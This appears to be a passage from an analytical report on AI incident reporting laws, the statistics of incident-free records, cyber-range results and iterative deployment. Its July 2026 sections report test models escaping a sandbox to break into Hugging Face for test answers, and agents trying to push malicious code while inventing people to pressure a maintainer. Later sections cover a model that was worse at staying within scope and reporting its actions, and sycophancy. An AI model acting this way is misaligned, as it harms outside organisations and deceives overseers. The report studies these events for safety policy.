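Voluntary collections miss most of the incidents that companies don't disclose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of systems used in areas such as hiring and credit will have to make similar reports to national authorities.

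In the United States, individual states impose the duty to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also give the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident.

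These laws put the duty to report on the people who have the logs, even if no journalist hears of the event. The laws should therefore be much better than press reports at catching serious cases inside companies.

Incident-reporting rules won't help much with counting incidents. Their thresholds are high. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, so near misses mostly fall outside the law. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. None of these rules requires developers to report how much their models are used, so a regulator that receives five reports from one company and one from another can't tell which has the safer model.

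### What 10,000 uses without an incident can rule out

Suppose, as an illustration, that people have used a model 10,000 times for some task without a single incident. If each use has a chance r of causing one, and the uses are independent, the probability of seeing none in n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

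The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With n at 10,000, the data can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 incidents.

A record with no incidents only puts an upper limit on the true rate, which may be far lower, or even zero. That limit falls only in proportion to use. To get it below one in a million, people would have to use the model 3 million times without an incident. For a harm that would kill thousands of people, one in a million is still much too high if agents run millions of sessions a day.

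The calculation also assumes that someone notices and records every incident. If only one in three is recorded, the ceiling triples to 9 in 10,000. It also assumes that the uses are independent. If the 10,000 uses come from 100 firms, each running the same routine 100 times, the record may be closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000, and the ceiling rises to about 3%.

The assumption most likely to fail as AI spreads is that future uses will resemble past ones. Early users tend to be enthusiasts who choose suitable tasks and check the results. Later users may be less careful, and firms often grant AI more access once a trial has gone well. Ten thousand supervised uses therefore provide very little evidence about other kinds of use. The assumption does not hold at all for attackers, who search for the one input in a billion that makes a model fail and then use it repeatedly.

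### How far a quiet year should change a belief

For many dangers, analysts want to know whether a model has a certain capability at all. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that a model has some dangerous capability. If the model has it and people use the model little, the chance of a visible incident within a year is 10%. If the model doesn't have it, there is still a 2% chance of something that looks like such an incident. Suppose the year then passes without anything that looks like an incident.

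By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability is now

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.479

or about 48%. The analyst has learned almost nothing, because a quiet year was very likely either way.

Now suppose that people use the model heavily, so that the capability would cause a visible incident with a probability of 80%. The same quiet year gives

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.169

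or about 17%, which is a real change of mind.

| Chance of a visible incident in a year if the model has the capability | Belief before | After a quiet year | After a year with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (low use) | 50% | 48% | 83% |
| 80% (high use) | 50% | 17% | 98% |

As the last column shows, when use is low, an incident would raise the analyst's belief by 33 percentage points, while a quiet year would lower it by only two. Ten quiet years in a row at low use, far longer than any AI model stays in service, would bring the belief down to 30%, still well above the 17% reached after a single quiet year of heavy use.

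The answer in this example depends mostly on the figures of 10% and 80%, which nobody knows for a real capability. They combine how often people try the relevant kind of use, how often it succeeds, whether safeguards stop it and whether anyone records the result. A developer with strong safeguards could have a year of high use with no recorded incidents even if its model had the capability, in which case 80% would be far too high. The false-alarm rate of 2% should probably rise with use as well, but this matters less, since raising it to 16% at high use moves the answer only from 17% to 19%.

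The example also assumes that the model and its uses stay the same all year. Suppose people used the model heavily for conversation that year without incident, and firms then let it run unattended on their networks. If the capability could do harm only on a network, the conversations never had an 80% chance of exposing it, and the analyst should return to an estimate close to 50%.

Better elicitation has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst's belief that the model has the capability has fallen to 17% when somebody publishes a new harness. The analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the harness would provide the capability if the model didn't already have it. The belief then rises to 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.30, or 42%, which reverses most of the drop from the quiet year without any new model or incident.

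### The jump in tested hacking ability

In cyber security, analysts can test what models can do instead of relying on incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the cyber range Zero Energy. This range is much harder than "The Last Ones", which Claude Mythos Preview completed in April.

Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the company. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they were given only this objective.

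| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The model succeeded 12 times out of 12, but its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, by the same reasoning that applies to a clean incident record.

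Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched it or responded. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped a stage AISI had meant them to complete. However, AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

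An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but not that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model succeed in every completed run. The targets differed, and the router mistake may explain part of the difference in results, but anyone who treated Irregular's result as the model's limit would have underestimated it.

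AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is much closer to the second criterion.

After a result like this, a quiet incident record adds very little evidence about capability. An analyst who is 95% sure that a model can break into hardened networks, and who sees a quiet year when use is low, should still be 94.6% sure. The record might show whether attackers have such models and use them.

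### 100,000 flaws and a steady 1.4%

Each software flaw in the public catalogue has a CVE number. VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 new CVE numbers in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count, which was slightly lower than VulnCheck's that week, puts the total for 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

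The optimistic reading is that AI has so far helped people who find and report security flaws more than people who exploit them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports this view from a VulnCheck researcher, and decent evidence supports it. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before, although far more flaws were available to them. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Garrity, in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, takes this as a strong sign that AI discovery hasn't yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks.

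But when the total doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited doubles too, from about 670 of 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,222. Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, also see growth. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025, a 67% higher monthly rate. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

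The 1.4% figure also has a denominator problem, because it is a share of recorded flaws, and the number recorded depends on how hard people look and who may file them. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because the CVE programme has widened the group of organisations that can issue CVE numbers. If AI tools added 50,000 obscure flaws that no attacker would use, and attackers behaved as they had the year before, the share would halve. It held steady, so either attackers became more active or the new flaws are about as useful to them as the old ones.

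Many of the flaws are also too new to judge. The scoreboard counted 57,883 in the first eight months, so around two fifths of the 100,222 appeared after August. In mid-November, most of those had been public for less than 80 days, the time a typical exploited flaw takes to reach a list. The share for 2026 will probably rise as more of them are added to the lists.

The lists also miss some exploited flaws. After VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, it set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that five of the flaws were being exploited within a day of receiving CVE numbers. The decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks in 23 days. No OpenEMR flaw was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so an analyst who relied on that list would have found no exploited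 OpenEMR flaws. VulnCheck sells this kind of monitoring and benefits from the comparison, but its decoys did record the attacks.

None of these figures shows whether an attacker used AI. A criminal can use an ordinary script to exploit a flaw that AI found, and an AI agent can exploit one that a person found in 2018. The figures are also hard to compare with AISI's result because VulnCheck's November count predates the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that release came with safeguards.

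AI has clearly helped people find flaws faster, and has probably sped up attacks by a smaller amount. Weak models can no longer explain why the records show no wave of attacks in this field. Light use by attackers, working safeguards and poor records each could, and the VulnCheck figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Repairs lag far behind discovery. Of 1,611 AI-found flaws that Garrity tracked against a 90-day disclosure deadline, 27 had a patch by 21 July. Attackers with similar tools could find many of the unpatched flaws.

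### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two separate tests of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had found no tampering with its public models. The company didn't know whose system it was.

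Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own models. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, after making them less likely to refuse hacking requests. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had begun containing it by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI called the event unprecedented.

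The other event took place at AISI between 25 and 28 July, when agents given a hacking challenge left the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI found no resulting harm, but it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

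AISI published something that incident reports usually lack, which is the number of runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest is large. The five other models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this proves much less, since their true rate could still be about 7%, more than double Sol's rate of one in 35. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

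GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both events, although it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. It had a stronger partner in the Hugging Face intrusion, so its share of that success is unclear. Even so, failing the hardest test did not rule out the model contributing to an attack on a real company.

### Would earlier records have predicted either event?

The public databases would not have helped anyone predict the two July events. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents arose before a system was deployed, and the most common type of system was one for making deepfake videos. Someone extrapolating from those entries would have forecast more fakes and more fraud. Both July events happened in tests, which the databases hardly cover, and neither involved a criminal.

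Capability tests were a better guide. OpenAI cites AISI's earlier finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex attacks, and concludes that this ability carries over to real systems. A careful reader of those tests could have said in June that a model might be able to break into a company, but the tests did not measure whether a model would do so without being asked. AISI admits that it hadn't thought it necessary to tell agents to leave real people alone, and that it was too slow to reconsider the open internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier models.

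The most useful warnings were in private records. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for months before the intrusion, and that the company had tried to stop them a few days earlier. Outsiders learned of this only in August.

Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cyber tests. Its testing partner had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic then searched its past transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

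Anthropic found four cases in 9.2 million transcripts, while AISI recorded problem behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only serious cases across a huge range of work, while AISI also logged smaller actions, in a single task that was very hard and sometimes looked impossible. A developer who pooled all the data would have concluded that such behaviour almost never happens. That is accurate for ordinary use, but it would have badly underestimated how often the behaviour would occur in the next hacking test.

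Reporting laws might not have produced an earlier public warning either. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of California's categories. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. It exempts tests designed to draw out that behaviour, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test falls under that exemption. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better, but it would have applied only after the break-in. The agents' earlier messages would probably not have met any reporting threshold.

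The AI Incident Database has since added the AISI event as Incident 1633, with four reports attached. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in 10 runs, but a tally of database entries counts the event once, the same as a single deepfake. AISI's own account is more useful than the entry for forecasting the next such event, because it gives the number of runs, the models, the safeguards that were off and the mistakes in the set-up. Developers could publish the same details about their own tests, including near misses and tests in which nothing went wrong.

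## Judging whether the delay gives useful safety feedback

People who welcome slow deployment usually argue that it lets developers see small failures first and correct them before anyone depends on the model for something important. This works only if the early failures resemble the later ones and somebody corrects them in time, and slow adoption doesn't guarantee either.

### The case for learning from use

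Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems gradually so that developers and society can learn from their use. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this approach on the grounds that nobody can predict every future problem from theory. In OpenAI's view, if powerful AI will arrive in a sudden leap, developers should treat today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as the company did with its early text generator GPT-2. But OpenAI now believes that progress is continuous, and that experience with the current model is therefore the best preparation for the next one.

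Real-world use reveals failures that tests miss. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two failures that look obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler case, where researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

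The best recent example is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained for long-running tasks and first made available for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, gave users more control and then restored limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports gradual exposure, but it is weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned all this before the public had the model.

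Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a firm gives a system important decisions only after the system has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to prepare for failures that aren't prevented. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who divide the governance of new technology into risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which mostly come after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment for risk analysis and precaution to work well. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Resilience still requires work in advance, such as setting up early-warning systems, protecting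 whistleblowers and helping software maintainers who want to use AI for defence.

Most of these policies would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, but wide access to powerful models, including open ones, is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads defences and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

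Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was an early critic of the company's version. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that the statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage had worked on the release of GPT-2, and he argued that the caution shown then was justified and fully consistent with iterative deployment. His objection is about the burden of proof. Iterative deployment can mean releasing a model widely until somebody proves harm, or starting small and expanding only after good results. Only the second approach makes it likely that the developer will learn about problems before most users have access.

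### How calm can mislead

Gradual promotion filters out clumsy systems but is much less effective against a model that behaves well only while it detects that people are checking. Such a model could pass every stage, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders can examine a model's internals and place controls outside it. The outside controls are the stronger defense, since methods for interpreting a model's internals remain unreliable. Such controls can work without knowledge of intentions. A bank, for example, can require a second signature on large payments without knowing the intentions of whoever prepared them.

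Ordinary use of AI provides very little feedback about misuse, because attackers don't expand their use gradually. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because they have patients, customers and regulators to consider, and criminals have none of these constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how people who intend harm use AI.

The observed system also changes as people give a model more access or write a better harness for it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a defender of iterative deployment can fairly answer that these changes come in steps and that the developer can watch each one. That answer doesn't hold once people have downloaded the model's weights.

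Finally, slow adoption doesn't slow changes to a product that people already use. Bengio and colleagues warn that applications in health care, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so one fault can appear in all of these applications at once. Hospitals may each have taken two years to adopt an AI assistant, but a faulty update could reach all of them on the same afternoon.

### Will small failures come first?

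In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan debated how much warning people will get. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety work.

Narayanan worries that many safety measures make the world fragile. If a measure meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading at all fails, people face the strongest version of the problem without having built up an "immune system" against weaker ones. He would rather assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and have defences improve along with the models.

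Cotra fears that AI companies might put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested, while using their best models mainly to speed up AI research. The rest of the world would then see few weaker versions before a far more capable AI arrived. She also doubts that people can rely on some AIs to keep others in check, because misaligned AIs might cooperate with each other.

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose minor failures of some kind happen m times as often as disastrous ones, and people notice and correctly understand a share q of the minor ones. If both kinds occur independently at steady rates, the chance that people get at least one usable warning before the first disaster is

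P = mq / (mq + 1)

If m is 100 and people understand every minor failure, P is 99%. If they understand only one in 100, P falls to 50%. P is also 50% if m is 1 and people understand every minor failure.

Narayanan expects m to be large. He thinks that if no warning comes, the most likely reason will be that people did too little of the right measurement, which means a low q in this formula. Cotra worries that m could be small for the most dangerous systems, and a model that waits for a good opportunity would break the assumption of steady rates. She agrees that a world with many small failures would be safer, but she isn't confident that we live in one.

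They disagree less about policy. Both want AI companies to disclose more about their internal use, which would raise q. Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could guide high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials and check who is buying them. But he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified before any outbreak, if the trial evidence were compelling and the pause would really keep the capability from attackers.

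Developments since then favour Cotra somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic now rely heavily on agents for their own research. This moves the heaviest use to places where customers can't observe it, so feedback from public products covers less of what matters. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were rapidly handing AI the work of team leaders, procurement decisions and control of significant money, but heavy use in research doesn't mean AI manages people or budgets at these companies.

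### Warning shots that people ignore

A warning shot is a harmful but limited event that shows a danger early enough for people to act on it. *Will there be warning shots?* gives several reasons not to count on one. It is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting frontier AI development.

The delay may not give useful safety feedback if people don't understand a failure well enough to learn from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood the spacecraft's components. AI developers mostly respond to bad behaviour in a model by retraining it until the behaviour becomes rare, which they can do without understanding the cause.

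Early signs of danger also tend to appear in their least alarming form. Models have tried to escape or deceive their developers, but mostly in contrived experiments and only some of the time. Each later case may then seem familiar because it is only slightly worse than the last. A clear disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they should hurry to build a better AI for defence.

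The supplement's main historical example is COVID-19. It argues that even the possibility that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic should have led countries to ban the riskiest research on viruses, and they didn't. The comparison is suggestive, but because the pandemic's origin is disputed, it is a poor guide to how people respond when the cause is clear. Aviation is a better guide. The supplement credits thorough investigation of every crash with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

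The events of July 2026 are partial evidence against the pessimists. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also concluded that isolated computing environments alone can't contain such models, and it now monitors every internal use that involves tools. This was a substantial response, but it isn't clean evidence that warning shots work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the intrusion, and early test results suggesting that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Nobody knows how much the company would have done after the intrusion alone.

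The warning also spread slowly. AISI's agents began acting against real targets four days after OpenAI's announcement. That is very little time to redesign a test programme, but a warning helps only if other organisations hear it and can act before they repeat the mistake.

### Five tests of useful feedback

These arguments suggest five conditions under which early use is a good guide to later safety.

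1. **The use observed includes the use that matters.** If the worry is an agent with access to a company's network, evidence has to come from agents with that access, or from a close imitation.
2. **People notice failures and trace them to the model.** A bank that records a bad payment as a clerical error learns nothing about its AI. Tracing should at least identify the training change, instruction or permission that made the failure possible.
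3. **The system observed is the one that will spread.** A new harness, new tools or the removal of a safeguard can make the old record irrelevant.
4. **Correction comes before use expands.** The developer needs the ability to withdraw or repair the system, and has to do it faster than adoption grows.
5. **The lesson holds for stronger models.** A fix that depends on the model being unable to find a way round it may stop working in the next generation.

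When use of a model is growing, harm increases faster than the time taken to correct a fault. Suppose people use a model 10,000 times a month for some task, use doubles every six months, and one use in 10,000 causes harm. If the developer corrects the fault in one month, people will have used the model about 10,600 times, with about one case of harm. If the correction takes a year, which is 12 times as long, they will have used it about 260,000 times, with about 26 cases, or about 25 times as much harm.

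A record that fails one of these tests can still be useful for a narrower purpose. For example, chatbot conversations are excellent evidence of how people and chatbots interact.

### Three cases

| Test | GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Ledger of AI-found flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the use that matters | Yes | Partly, through tests | Partly |
| Failures noticed and traced | Mostly | Noticed; cause not public | Yes |
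| Same system that will spread | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Corrected before use expands | No | Yes | No |
| Lesson holds for stronger models | Partly | Unknown | Probably |

**The flattering GPT-4o.** In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for this behaviour before release. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, OpenAI released the update. It later suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

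This is probably the best public example of a developer learning from deployment. OpenAI found a plausible cause within days of real use, and the lesson that people reward flattery should apply to stronger models too. But the update went to a product with hundreds of millions of users, so slow diffusion did not limit the harm. The expert testers' doubts also show that OpenAI could have learned much of this earlier. The fix was incomplete, since *Will there be warning shots?* describes sycophancy as still a problem in August 2025, after high-profile cases in which users had developed psychosis or died by suicide.

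OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026), but it cancelled the release in September. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

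Customers never used the model, so OpenAI learned nothing from public deployment in this case. Tests caught the problem before release. Internal deployment may have helped indirectly, because in July OpenAI had built new tests from failures that occurred while its staff used its long-running model. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed any of those tests, a small internal trial prevented a much larger failure after release. OpenAI hasn't publicly established that connection, and disclosing it would be valuable.

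Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total (217/5,083). The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and some reports were presumably recent.

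Feedback is plentiful in this case, because the ledger shows which flaws the models can find and how slowly people fix them. But it doesn't lead to correction fast enough, because AI finds flaws faster than maintainers, many of them volunteers, can fix them. A stronger model would find more flaws and lengthen the queue unless AI also took over much of the repair work. The ledger also comes from defenders, so it provides little evidence of what attackers are doing with similar models.

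In 2025, Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place", but said he would reconsider if the balance shifted towards attackers as capabilities rose. A long list of unrepaired flaws is a reason to measure that balance directly, as he recommended, with regular contests between automated attackers and defenders. The list doesn't prove that the balance has shifted, since attackers also have to find and exploit the flaws.

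### Do quiet periods lower precautions?

A lack of accidents could plausibly make people careless, but there is little direct evidence of this in AI, and the closest examples all have other possible explanations. Human code review fell at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which looks like growing trust after a period with few problems, but reviewers there also had twice as much work. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its required assessments, but a lack of accidents may not have been the reason. Competition could produce the same changes, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

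Some evidence suggests that companies also take precautions before serious harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, a year without an AI catastrophe. Several also added safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had used their models to make such a weapon.

AISI's delay in reconsidering open internet access for its tests suggests a more modest version of the claim. AISI kept the same precaution as capability grew, and nothing in the record prompted anyone to review it. A proper study would track testing time, permissions and human approvals at several developers, and compare quiet months with the months after an incident. Without such a study, complacency is a reasonable worry but not an established effect.

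### Acting before the evidence is complete

Policymakers can't just wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute what they call the "evidence dilemma" partly to developers, who keep much of the information private and often have internal models more capable than any outsiders can study. The problem is worse because the best models improve from month to month while major laws take years.

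Narayanan and Kapoor reject the obvious approach of estimating the probability of an AI disaster and weighing it against the downsides of acting to prevent it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past cases, but AI catastrophes have no such history, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They also think governments lose legitimacy when they restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a licensing regime based on someone's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, but a weaker one to a safeguard based on an ability that models have demonstrated.

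If-then commitments take that approach. A developer decides in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard, and several already do this in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example. In September 2026, the company concluded, without waiting for an attack on a customer, that Astra's hacking ability met the "Critical" threshold in its framework, which required stronger safeguards for release.

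### A decision rule

A precaution can wait for observed harm if the first harms would be limited and reversible, somebody would notice them quickly, and the developer could correct the fault faster than use would grow. If any of these conditions is not met, the precaution should be based on tested capability, with a safety margin, and be in place before the relevant use begins, including use within the developer's own organization.

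| Decision | What should trigger it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a chatbot's tone or correcting everyday errors | Observed harm, after a release to a small group | Users notice, and the developer can reverse the change |
| Expanding help for displaced workers | Job and wage data | The harm builds up gradually, and money can repair some of it |
| Safeguards against help with biological weapons | Tested capability | One success could kill many people |
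| Containing and monitoring agents that have tools | Tested capability, including for internal use | An agent can act faster than people can respond |
| Releasing a model's weights | Tested capability, with a larger margin | Nobody can recall them |
| Incident reporting and capacity to repair software | Neither; start now | They help under almost any forecast |

To apply the rule, people only have to judge whether they could recover from the first bad event, which is often easier than agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. The rule will still produce false alarms. A test may show that a model has an ability no attacker would bother to use, and the resulting safeguard may block legitimate work. The response to a test result should therefore be the least restrictive measure that reliably prevents the harm. Screening the materials used to make pathogens, which Narayanan prefers, is a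 good example, although it would need to work before anyone relied on it in place of safeguards on the model.

Loosening a precaution deserves the same care as adding one. Suppose a developer limits a powerful hacking model to 200 vetted security teams, and a year passes without an incident. That record is reassuring about vetted teams, but it is a poor reason to open the model to everybody because it doesn't cover criminal use, which is the use that matters. A much stronger reason would be evidence that safeguards withstand skilled attackers, or that maintainers now repair flaws within days.

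A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision about acceptable risk before release. OpenAI has said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its latest proposal would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage to a company that holds back while its rivals continue. The proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.
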